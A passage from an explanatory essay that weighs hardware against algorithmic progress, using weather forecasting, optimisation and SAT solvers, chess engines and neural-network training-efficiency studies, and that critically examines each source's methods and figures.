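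The paper gives inconsistent figures for that growth. In one place it reports that the agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, or 48.2% a year. But 48.2% a year compounded over 61 years gives a factor of 26 billion, and a trillion-fold increase would require 57% a year. A line fitted to the data gives 51.3% a year, which implies a factor of 95 billion. Elsewhere the paper gives a factor of 1.6 million without stating the period. The fitted rate seems the safest, because it uses all 27 observations and not just the first and last. It is also consistent with the forecast data, since growth of 51.3% a year from 1972 to 2017 amounts to about eight tenfold increases. The estimate of a third of a degree does not depend on which total is correct.

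Computing power statistically explains 94% of the variation in three-day errors and 73% in seven-day errors. The remaining 6 to 27% is not a measure of what algorithms contributed, because computing power and accuracy both rose for decades, and any other factor that rose steadily would fit about as well. Observations are an obvious candidate. Forecasters now draw on over 10,000 surface stations, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft and 30 weather satellites, among other sources, and better data on current weather improves a forecast regardless of the computer used. If algorithms improved as computing power grew, the 94% would include some of their effect too.

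Thompson and colleagues answer that the agency tests cause and effect directly. For example, it can let a calculation that must normally finish in an hour run for two, and check whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that more computation helps, but they don't show how much of the improvement since 1972 came from computation. Thompson and colleagues also credit "the algorithms needed to harness it".

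It is also uncertain whether the agency's extra computing power came from better hardware or bigger budgets. Thompson and colleagues say that costs rose enormously in all the fields they studied, but they had too little data on the cost of weather computers. If price-performance improved tenfold every 7.7 years, the rate AI Impacts trusts most for floating-point operations, spending must have grown about a thousandfold since 1956 to reach the fitted total. Nordhaus's series for general computing implies that price-performance grew about 61% a year from 1955 to 2006, faster than the agency's computing power, which would have let the agency keep up without spending more.

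These data stop in 2017, before neural networks could compete seriously with conventional forecasting models. A network learns from decades of past weather, and once trained it can produce a forecast with a tiny fraction of the computation a conventional simulation needs. The rate of a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computation therefore applies to conventional models and is a poor guide to what additional computation will achieve now. Much of the computation behind a network's forecasts also takes place before it runs, because conventional models helped to reconstruct the weather records it learns from.

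### Fusion and other simulations

Grace's evidence on physics simulation comes mainly from one chart in the second volume (2004) of *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*. It shows the "effective" speed of programs that simulate magnetic fusion, in which magnetic fields confine a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Effective speed counts a saving in operations as if the machine had become faster. Judging from the chart, Grace concluded that hardware and other improvements each contributed about half of the exponential growth in effective speed.

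This is weak evidence that hardware and algorithms contributed equally. The chart had little explanation, and its other lines seem to describe several different applications. Grace notes that the report argued for funding such simulations, so its contributors had a reason to choose examples with impressive progress.

The same volume gives a more lopsided example, simulations of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnets. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up these simulations a thousandfold, and better theory and algorithms contributed another factor of ten million. Those gains equal 32% a year for hardware and 91% a year for algorithms, so algorithms account for 70% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Grace calls this evidence anecdotal. The example comes from a passage arguing that algorithms have usually contributed more than hardware to materials science,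 and anyone making that argument would naturally pick a case where the difference was large.

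## Old and new programs on the same machine: optimisation, logic solvers and chess

A re-run experiment times old and new programs on the same machine, or one program on old and new machines. It is the cleanest way to separate hardware progress from algorithmic progress. The residual method relies on an assumption about how much the machines improved, whereas a re-run measures that improvement using the programs being studied.

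A complete experiment runs both the old and the new program on both the old and the new machine. It therefore measures the hardware gain with each program and the algorithmic gain on each machine. If the new program brings a larger gain on the new machine than on the old one, no single percentage describes what algorithms contributed. Few researchers have run all four combinations, because working computers from the 1990s are scarce, old programs often won't start on new ones, and a job that takes a minute today might have taken years then.

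### What optimisation solvers do

Linear programming finds the quantities that give the best total within a set of limits, when each quantity counts towards the total and the limits in proportion to its size. Suppose a workshop earns $3 on a chair and $5 on a table. A chair takes one hour and three planks, a table takes two hours and four planks, and the workshop has 40 hours and 95 planks. The best plan is 15 chairs and 12.5 tables, which earns $107.50. With two unknowns, the possible plans form a polygon, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The classic algorithm, the simplex method, moves from one corner to a neighbouring one as long as the total improves.

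The workshop can sell only whole chairs and tables, so its problem is an integer program. Rounding the linear program's solution is unreliable, because 15 chairs and 13 tables would take 41 hours, which is too many, while 15 chairs and 12 tables would earn only $105. A solver splits the problem into two linear programs, one with at most 12 tables and one with at least 13. The best plan in the second is 14 chairs and 13 tables, which earns $107. The first can't beat $107 even if fractions are allowed, so the solver discards it and has proved that $107 is the best possible.

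On large problems, the splitting can produce too many subproblems to solve. Solvers limit it with cuts, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory proposed one kind in the late 1950s, but programmers didn't find that it worked well in practice until the 1990s. By the end of that decade, according to *Operational Research* (2023), researchers were routinely solving real integer problems with thousands of unknowns and hundreds of constraints. No known method is fast on every integer program, though, and in 1999 Gérard Cornuéjols and Milind Dawande described a family of problems that the standard approach failed to solve.

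Worst-case step counts are a poor guide to how well these programs perform in practice, as with the travelling salesman problem. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) contrasts two ways of solving linear programs. The ellipsoid method has the better worst-case bound, because it always finishes in polynomial time, but nobody has written a version that performs well. The dual simplex method has no such guarantee, yet improved versions of it produced what the book calls "astonishing computational results".

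### The 43-million-fold speedup

The US president's science advisers based their 2010 claim about algorithms on a single linear program. Martin Grötschel, a German mathematician, estimated that a production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times faster. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to processors and about 43,000 to algorithms. Over those 15 years, hardware made solving the model 1.6 times faster each year and algorithms made it 2.0 times faster, so algorithms account for 61% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale.

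At least one of the four cells is an extrapolation, because nobody ran a program for 82 years. The hardware factor also matches a doubling every 18 months almost exactly, which suggests that Grötschel may have taken it from a rule of thumb instead of timing the same program on both machines. Experts are also more likely to remember examples with very large speedups, so a planning model that became 43 million times faster to solve may not be typical. The advisers also cited his estimate that algorithms for integer programs improved 30,000-fold between 1991 and 2008, or 83% a year. Grace applies her warning about well-known problems to integer programming in particular.

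Robert Bixby's tests use many more problems. He compared successive releases of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on the same hardware. One comparison of CPLEX versions that Grace reproduces covers 1,852 integer problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* takes its 13-month doubling time from Bixby's tests, and notes that he was chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to demonstrate large gains. It also partly attributes the trend's steadiness to the number of problems. A new idea may suddenly make one kind of problem easy, but it changes an average over hundreds of problems only slightly.

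*Algorithmic progress in language models* describes a study by Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022) that compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from 2020. They found that algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for integer programs, while hardware had become about 20 times faster.

| Comparison | Period | Hardware, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Algorithms' share (logarithmic) |
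|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel, one linear program | 1988–2003 | 58% | 104% | 61% |
| Koch and colleagues, linear programs | 2001–2020 | 17% | 12% | 42% |
| Koch and colleagues, integer programs | 2001–2020 | 17% | 23% | 57% |

Although the shares are fairly similar, the rates differ. If integer solvers had kept improving after 2001 by 83% a year, the rate implied by both Grötschel's figure and the 580,000-fold gain reported by Bertsimas and colleagues, they would have gained a factor of 50 in about six and a half years instead of 19. Some of the difference probably reflects a real slowdown, but the studies also used different problems and may have averaged the results differently. Hardware progress also slowed, which matters for whether the two kinds of progress have a common cause.

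### How time limits and averages change the answer

Testers can't let a weak program run forever, so they set a time limit. Suppose an old solver would need 100 hours for a problem that a new one solves in a minute. The true speedup is 6,000-fold. If the tester stops the old solver after an hour and records an hour, the speedup appears to be only 60-fold. If the tester drops the problem because the old solver never finished, the speedup isn't counted. Either choice hides the largest gains, since the old solver runs out of time mostly on problems where the new one has improved most. In Bixby's tests, too, old solvers reached the limit more often than new ones, so *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* calls his result conservative.

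The choice of problems can also exaggerate progress. A tester who keeps only problems that today's programs can solve leaves out all those on which nobody has made progress.

The type of average matters even without a limit. If three problems have speedups of 1, 10 and a million, the median speedup is 10, the geometric mean is 215, and the arithmetic mean is over 300,000. All three averages are valid, but someone who only needs to solve the first problem has gained nothing.

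Graphics processors make the comparison harder still. They run the simplex method poorly because it takes many small steps that each depend on the last. Some newer solvers for linear programs mostly multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly. Such a solver may be slower than simplex on an ordinary processor, and a machine from 2001 has no suitable chip. The gain then comes from the program and the chip together, and the result in the cell for the new program on the old machine would be misleadingly poor.

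### Logic solvers: guessing and learning

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Each condition, or clause, lists alternatives, at least one of which must be true. For example, a problem might have three clauses: "not x, or y"; "not x, or not y, or z"; and "not y, or not z". If x is true, the first clause requires y to be true. The second then requires z to be true and the third requires it to be false, so x must be false. Engineers translate questions about chip designs, among other things, into SAT problems with many thousands of clauses.

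The dominant solvers of the early 1990s guessed a value, followed its consequences and backed up when they reached a contradiction. This approach is called DPLL, after its inventors' initials. In the late 1990s programmers added conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which guesses were responsible and adds a new clause forbidding that combination. DPLL solvers didn't add such clauses, so one that had made twenty unrelated guesses before reaching a contradiction could reach the same contradiction repeatedly.

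In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested old and new solvers on both an old and a new machine. They took the idea from Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about integer programming. The old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a server bought in 2019. They gave three old and three new solvers the same 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

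| Problems solved out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine solved more problems on average than old solvers on the new machine (94 versus 80). The two teams, each with three solvers, tie at 124 if a problem counts as solved when at least one solver in the team finishes it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

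Replacing both the machine and the solvers raised the average by 138 problems. The new machine alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, so about half of the improvement appeared only when both were new. Hardware therefore accounts for 20% of the improvement if it is upgraded first and 70% if it is upgraded second. A Shapley decomposition, which averages the two orders, attributes 45% to hardware and 55% to algorithms, but those figures don't show how strongly each depended on the other.

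Individual solvers show the same dependence. Twenty years of better hardware helped Grasp solve three more problems and helped siege solve 56 more. MapleSat19, which won the main competition of 2019, was the best of the six on the new machine, but on the old machine it solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect its programmers tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

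The comparison also included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods, which removes most of the difference in programming skill. His DPLL solver, which uses an older method, finished 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his newer CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. Faster hardware therefore didn't help the older method on its own, but when an extra program simplified the clauses first, the DPLL solver finished 45 problems on the new machine.

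Several choices favoured the new solvers. The problems came from competitions up to 2013, long after the old solvers' programmers had finished, and many developers have used the same set to tune newer solvers. Fichte and colleagues also counted improvements in operating systems and compilers as software progress. They could use only old solvers that had survived in working form. Binaries of BerkMin, a successful early rival, wouldn't run on a modern system, and the source code of siege seems to be lost.

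Other choices in the test limited the benefit it could show from newer hardware. Each solver used a single processor core, so extra cores brought no benefit. Memory limits were the same on both machines, so the new machine's 128 gigabytes gave it no advantage. The old machine had 1.5 gigabytes, which was unusually large for its time, because modern operating systems and solvers need at least one gigabyte. The new solvers on the new machine solved over 95% of the problems, which left little room to show further progress.

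The experiment counts solved problems, so the rate of speedup is better estimated from competition results. Grace compared the best times on 189 SAT problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average a problem took 35% less time two years later, so solvers became about 24% faster a year. That is more than the 5 to 15% in her summary, and about 60% of the rate of hardware that doubles in speed every two years. The organisers changed to a newer processor in 2011, so a little of the gain may come from hardware.

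Solution times fell faster for hard problems than for easy ones, by 24% a year for problems that had originally taken more than 100 seconds and by 9% for those that had taken less than one. Retrospective surveys report faster progress partly because they tend to use hard problems that later became easy. In a set that the researcher João Marques-Silva chose to illustrate progress, the time to solve one problem fell from half an hour in 1994 to a tenth of a second in 1996, perhaps partly because machines were faster. Another was still unsolved after 50 minutes in 2001.

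### Chess ratings and what speed adds to them

Chess programs have the longest continuous record of performance. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) recommends chess as a measure of progress because a game draws on calculation, memory and long-term planning, yet yields a simple result. The result goes into an Elo rating, as in Go. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is:

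expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the expected ratio of game points won to game points lost by ten. A steady gain in rating therefore means exponential growth in that ratio, which is why researchers compare it with exponential growth in hardware.

Grace found that the best programs had gained around 50 points a year for four decades, and they have kept up this pace since. *PAWN* (2026) puts the first version of Stockfish, now the leading program, at an estimated 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692. Stockfish first appeared in 2008, so the gain is about 55 points a year. Under the formula, the first version would be expected to score less than half a point in 100 games against the latest.

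Dividing these gains between hardware and algorithms requires knowing how many points a faster machine adds. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program BELLE against each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. David Levy and Monty Newborn, who reported the tests, estimated that searching one level deeper requires a machine six times as fast. At 200 points per level, that gives about 77 points per doubling of speed.

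Levy and Newborn tried to confirm the 200 points against history. Between 1978 and 1989, the best programs did gain about 200 points for each level that faster hardware allowed. But if hardware explains the whole gain, programmers achieved nothing in eleven years, which Grace finds implausible. Later data show that software does matter. On equivalent hardware, version 4.1 of the chess program Rybka is rated about 200 points above version 1.1, the best of 2006.

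The rating gain from doubling a computer's speed has also fallen as programs have become stronger. *The New Chess World Champion* reports that estimates of this gain dropped from 50 to about 30 points in ten years. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association switched to test machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and 64-bit software, and ratings rose by only 120 points on average. Grace estimates that the doubling of speed contributed between 0 and 30 of those points.

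Estimates like the one for Go multiply an assumed number of doublings by an assumed number of points per doubling. Robert Hyatt compared software directly by running the 1995 version of his program Crafty and a version from 15 years later on the same machine. The newer version was 360 points stronger. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* compares this gain with the gain from hardware, which had become about 1,000 times faster, or ten doublings. Hyatt's own tests suggested 80 points per doubling, or 800 points in total, so the post credits software with about a third of the progress. That share changes considerably with other published values for a doubling.

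| Points per doubling of speed | Points from hardware 1,000 times faster | Software's share, with 360 points from software |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 800 | 31% |
| 50 | 500 | 42% |
| 30 | 300 | 55% |

Hyatt measured the 360 points, but the thousandfold hardware gain is an estimate. The old version of Crafty might also have gained more or less from ten doublings than his tests suggested.

### A modern engine at historical speeds

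A tester can imitate an old machine by limiting how many positions a new chess program examines. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines before chess programmers adopted neural networks. "Hardware overhang" means that machines are already fast enough for a task but nobody has found a good enough algorithm. The natural benchmark was 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary personal computer processor from 1994.

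A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) revised that date to 1997. Hippke had made the first estimate by converting processors' general speed ratings into chess speed. The second used measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish 8 examines on old processors. Programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level on personal computers until about 2006, so better algorithms would have reached it roughly a decade sooner. The revised dates are still approximate, because Hippke allows for an error of a factor of a few in matching speeds to years.

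The measurements behind this come from a series of matches in which Hippke had Stockfish 8 play a copy of itself with half the thinking time. Hippke then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all.

| Positions examined per move | Rating at start and end | Average points lost per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
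| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The individual steps are noisy, but doubling the speed clearly raises the rating far more on a slow machine than on a fast one. By these results, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's rating of 2860 with fewer than 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, according to Thompson and colleagues, so it examined more than 100,000 in a thousandth of a second. The comparison is loose because computer and human ratings don't use exactly the same scale.

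Converting rating points into a speedup is risky because the value of a doubling varies so much. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures Stockfish's algorithmic progress with the formula exp(ΔE/143), where ΔE is the gain in points. Under this formula, 99 points equal one doubling, whereas at the top of Hippke's ladder 97 points equal four. The same improvement in rating could therefore count as a twofold or a sixteenfold gain in efficiency. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Stockfish's developers test most changes in very fast games, where the program examines fewer positions and extra speed adds more points.

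### Old engines on new machines

The opposite test is to run an old program on a new machine. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how large the gap was. Collecting even ten draws would have taken an estimated 15 days of computation.

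Hippke then compared two more closely matched programs, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. That is five doublings from algorithms and three from hardware, so algorithms account for 63% of the doublings. Algorithms improved by 54% a year and hardware by 30%.

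The result is less certain when measured in rating points. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions is 631 points in Stockfish's own tests, but 379 on a rating list that includes many other programs. Hippke therefore attributes 30 to 50% of the gain to hardware. The 30% seems better founded, because matches between versions of the same program exaggerate differences, and both the 631 points and, apparently, the 189 come from such matches. All of this applies to games of 30 seconds or less per player. Hippke expects longer games to give a similar result but hasn't tested them.

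### Why the order of comparison changes the split

Tom Adamczewski (2022), in *The relative importance of hardware and software progress*, concludes that hardware was about twice as important as software in chess. In Hippke's test of Stockfish 3 and 13, better algorithms were worth five doublings of computing power, while hardware provided three. The results differ partly because they cover different years and programs, but even a single pair of programs can support either conclusion.

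Programmers write a chess engine for the machines of their time. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) therefore counts software that is better adapted to bigger computers as a third factor, besides better software and bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches. The first would find how little computation a new engine needs to beat an old one running on a machine of its time. The second, the only one to include the benefit of adaptation, would find how much computation the old engine needs to beat the new one running on a new machine.

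Going by Hippke's graphs, Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer championship with roughly a fiftieth of the computation used by Fritz, the winner. Hardware improved well over a thousandfold in the two decades between the two programs. On this comparison, algorithms supplied fewer than six doublings and hardware at least ten, so hardware was nearly twice as important, much as Adamczewski found. But algorithms contributed far more than hardware if the comparison is how much computation Fritz would need to play like Stockfish 8. Fritz gains so little from further doublings that it would need an enormous amount, if it could reach that level at all.

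Taking logarithms doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the effect of order only when an algorithm brings the same speedup on every machine, as in the example of the 1,000-hour job. For chess engines, the speedup differs between machines. If one plots each engine's rating against the computation it uses, the algorithmic gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves. The old engine's curve flattens sooner, so the distance is larger at higher ratings. The distance at low ratings is the one to use for estimating what a project with modern methods could have done in 1995, and the distance at high ratings is the one to use for estimating how long 1995 methods would have taken to reach today's play.

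Too little memory has a similar effect. If a new program needs more memory than the old machine has, as the number field sieve did for 240-digit numbers, adopting the program first brings no benefit, and the whole improvement is attributed to the new machine when it is bought later. If the machine comes first, whatever the program adds is attributed to the program. Hippke held memory constant in the 2020 experiment, as Fichte and colleagues did for SAT solvers. This probably makes little difference for conventional chess engines, since changing the amount of memory alters Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

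Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 points on a 1990s Pentium, and that some older machines might be unable to run a network that large. Since 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions, which made it noticeably more efficient. Such a network runs quickly on an ordinary processor, so it could also help a fairly old computer.

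However, training a network takes far more computation than playing a game with it, and a re-run experiment counts only the computation used to play. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays at about 2300 points on a single processor core, even when it explores just one line of play per move. The commenter said that older programs can't match this even on large clusters. In a re-run, the whole difference would count as algorithmic progress, although nobody in the 1990s had the hardware to train such a network. Christiano wanted to exclude, or at least measure, any knowledge that a new engine's makers had produced with more computation than the old engine's makers could have afforded.

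Another participant objected to using chess at all. If programs have improved steadily on a problem for seventy years, no single breakthrough solved it, so its record may understate how suddenly algorithms can improve elsewhere. SAT and integer programming also have long records, and researchers kept standard sets of test problems for both. Experiments that re-run old programs rarely cover fields in which one paper made an impossible task easy, because no old program in those fields worked well enough to compare with new ones.

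## Training-cost studies: algorithmic progress in neural networks

To study algorithmic progress in neural networks, researchers measure how much computation it takes to train a network to a fixed score, and how quickly that amount falls. Re-running old programs is of little use here, because early programs couldn't do most of today's tasks. Researchers also can't count the steps on paper, because no formula gives the amount of training a network needs to reach a given accuracy. Nearly all of their data begins in 2012, so it covers only about a quarter of the fifty years in Barnett's comparison.

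### Training compute and effective compute

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training shows the network many examples and repeatedly changes the parameters to reduce its errors. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. For a language model it is roughly:

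training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If a better method reaches the same score a few years later with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. A developer who then uses 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP with the better method has ten times the original model's training compute but forty times its effective compute, because the old method would have needed 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to get the same result.

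That last step assumes that a fourfold gain measured on a small model is still fourfold on a larger one. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, uses effective compute as its main input, but lists as a limitation that one multiplier can't capture gains that vary with scale. Much of the current dispute is about how much the gains vary.

### Retraining old image classifiers

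*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, gave the first widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress. Their benchmark was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. AlexNet's five top-ranked labels included the correct one for 79.1% of the images it was tested on from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They retrained later networks, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and recorded how much computation each had used when it first matched AlexNet's accuracy.

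By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less computation to train than AlexNet had needed in 2012 to classify photographs with the same accuracy. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months, while hardware whose performance doubles every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period. The efficiency gain can come both from learning in fewer passes through the photographs and from doing less arithmetic in each pass.

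| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogleNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogleNet did more arithmetic per pass than AlexNet and still came out ahead, because it learned so much faster.

Small choices affect these figures. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have made the measured gain 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the adjustments to the newer networks shrank during training, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold with little effect on final accuracy.

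They found a similar rate for a higher level of accuracy on ImageNet and faster rates on some other tasks. In translation from English to French, for example, a 2017 model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less computation. The cost in dollars can fall even faster. Entrants in one contest cut the price of training an image classifier from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. But part of that drop came from cheaper cloud computing and programs that kept the chips busier, neither of which reduces the number of operations.

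The choice of performance target affects the estimate most. An early network can reach an easy target with only a little more computation than a later one, so better methods seem to have saved little. It might never reach a hard target, which makes the saving enormous or undefined. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the rate from the AlexNet comparison could vary by about a factor of ten depending on the target.

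### Fitting a curve to published results

To avoid relying on one target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to the published accuracy of many ImageNet classifiers at once. Leaving out random error, it is:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(training compute)

D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(number of training images)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either computation or images holds accuracy down. The terms containing the year represent algorithmic progress. The fit gives 0.159 for a₂ and 0.154 for a₃, so a year of algorithmic progress raises C as much as multiplying the training compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. At that rate, the compute requirement halves every eight months, close to the paper's central estimate of nine. The estimate for b₂ is too small to distinguish from zero,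 so newer methods mainly made better use of computation, not images.

The share of progress that the fitted equation attributes to algorithms depends on which networks are compared. Algorithms account for 65% of the improvement in accuracy between AlexNet and ResNet-50, but 41% between AlexNet and BiT-L, a later and much larger network.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Its measure of performance is loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The preferred equation is:

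loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

effective parameters = parameters × e^(g × years since the reference date)

effective data = tokens × e^(h × years since the reference date)

A and B depend on the test text, while the other constants are the same for every model. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency multiply. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

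The estimated halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain per year, which people usually round to three.

Both studies separate algorithms from scale by assuming that the quality of methods depends only on the date. Two models released in the same month are therefore treated as having equally good algorithms, and any difference between them is attributed to size, data or chance. A year of progress also helps a small model exactly as much as a large one, because the year changes only the effective quantities and not the exponents α and β.

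Neither part of the assumption is true. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and if those with the most computation also have the best methods, the equation will attribute some of the gains from those methods to computation. It will then overstate the effect of extra computation and so understate how much computation a year of progress replaces. Other patterns would bias the result the opposite way. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill argues that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The review's author, who also worked on the language model study, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

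The data can't settle the other part either. The study tested about 90 versions of its equation, and some with exponents that change over time predicted held-out results nearly as well as the preferred version.

These problems matter most for the study's best-known figure, that algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The figure comes from the ten best-fitting versions of the equation, whose pooled halving time is 7.8 months. A halving time of 8.4 months gives only about a 7,400-fold improvement over nine years, and the ends of the confidence interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* itself calls the extrapolation naive and points out that no comparison in its data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The study attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance over the same period to growth in computation, and the rest to algorithms.

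### Taking a modern model apart

If methods became thousands of times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* using ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time and measure how much more computation the model then needs.

The experiments started with a small transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. A transformer relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once, whereas its main predecessor, the LSTM, reads them in order and carries forward a summary. Newer ways of encoding word order, keeping values in a stable range and adjusting parameters each reduced training compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including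 the move from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other work for inventions they couldn't test: a factor of 2 from networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 from better data, and 1.6 from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with these, the total gain was only 76-fold.

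Their explanation for the missing gains is scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with the training budget. Suppose the reducible part of the loss, meaning the part that more training can remove, follows a power law for each method:

old method: loss = a ÷ computeᵖ

new method: loss = b ÷ compute^q

If p and q are equal, the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every compute budget. If q is larger than p, that factor grows without limit, in proportion to compute^(q/p − 1).

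In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves, extrapolated to 2017 computing budgets, give the transformer a 77-fold advantage. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold reduction in computation from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer trained in the way that was usual at the time. But a modern transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent, so those improvements reduce computation by a factor that stays roughly constant with scale.

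The other gain that grows with scale came from a better way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between more parameters and more tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations are nearly the same for small models but diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 2023 the newer one was reducing the training compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

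Multiplying this by the 2.6-fold gain from everything that doesn't depend on scale gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues note that the 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times their own total, but they assign both to 2012–2023, whereas the earlier study counts from 2014. The yearly rates are 2.1-fold and about 3-fold, a modest difference given the uncertainty of both. The studies disagree mainly about small models. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold that hardware gains by doubling every two years for a decade.

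The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the training budget. Measured against an LSTM, a transformer therefore appears to become 63% more efficient every year even if nobody invents anything. Adding networks that use only some of their parameters to a standard transformer doubles its efficiency at any budget, so the growth rate of that gain is zero. The same difficulty came up with chess engines, where the measured gain depends on the level of play.

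### How far the small experiments can stretch

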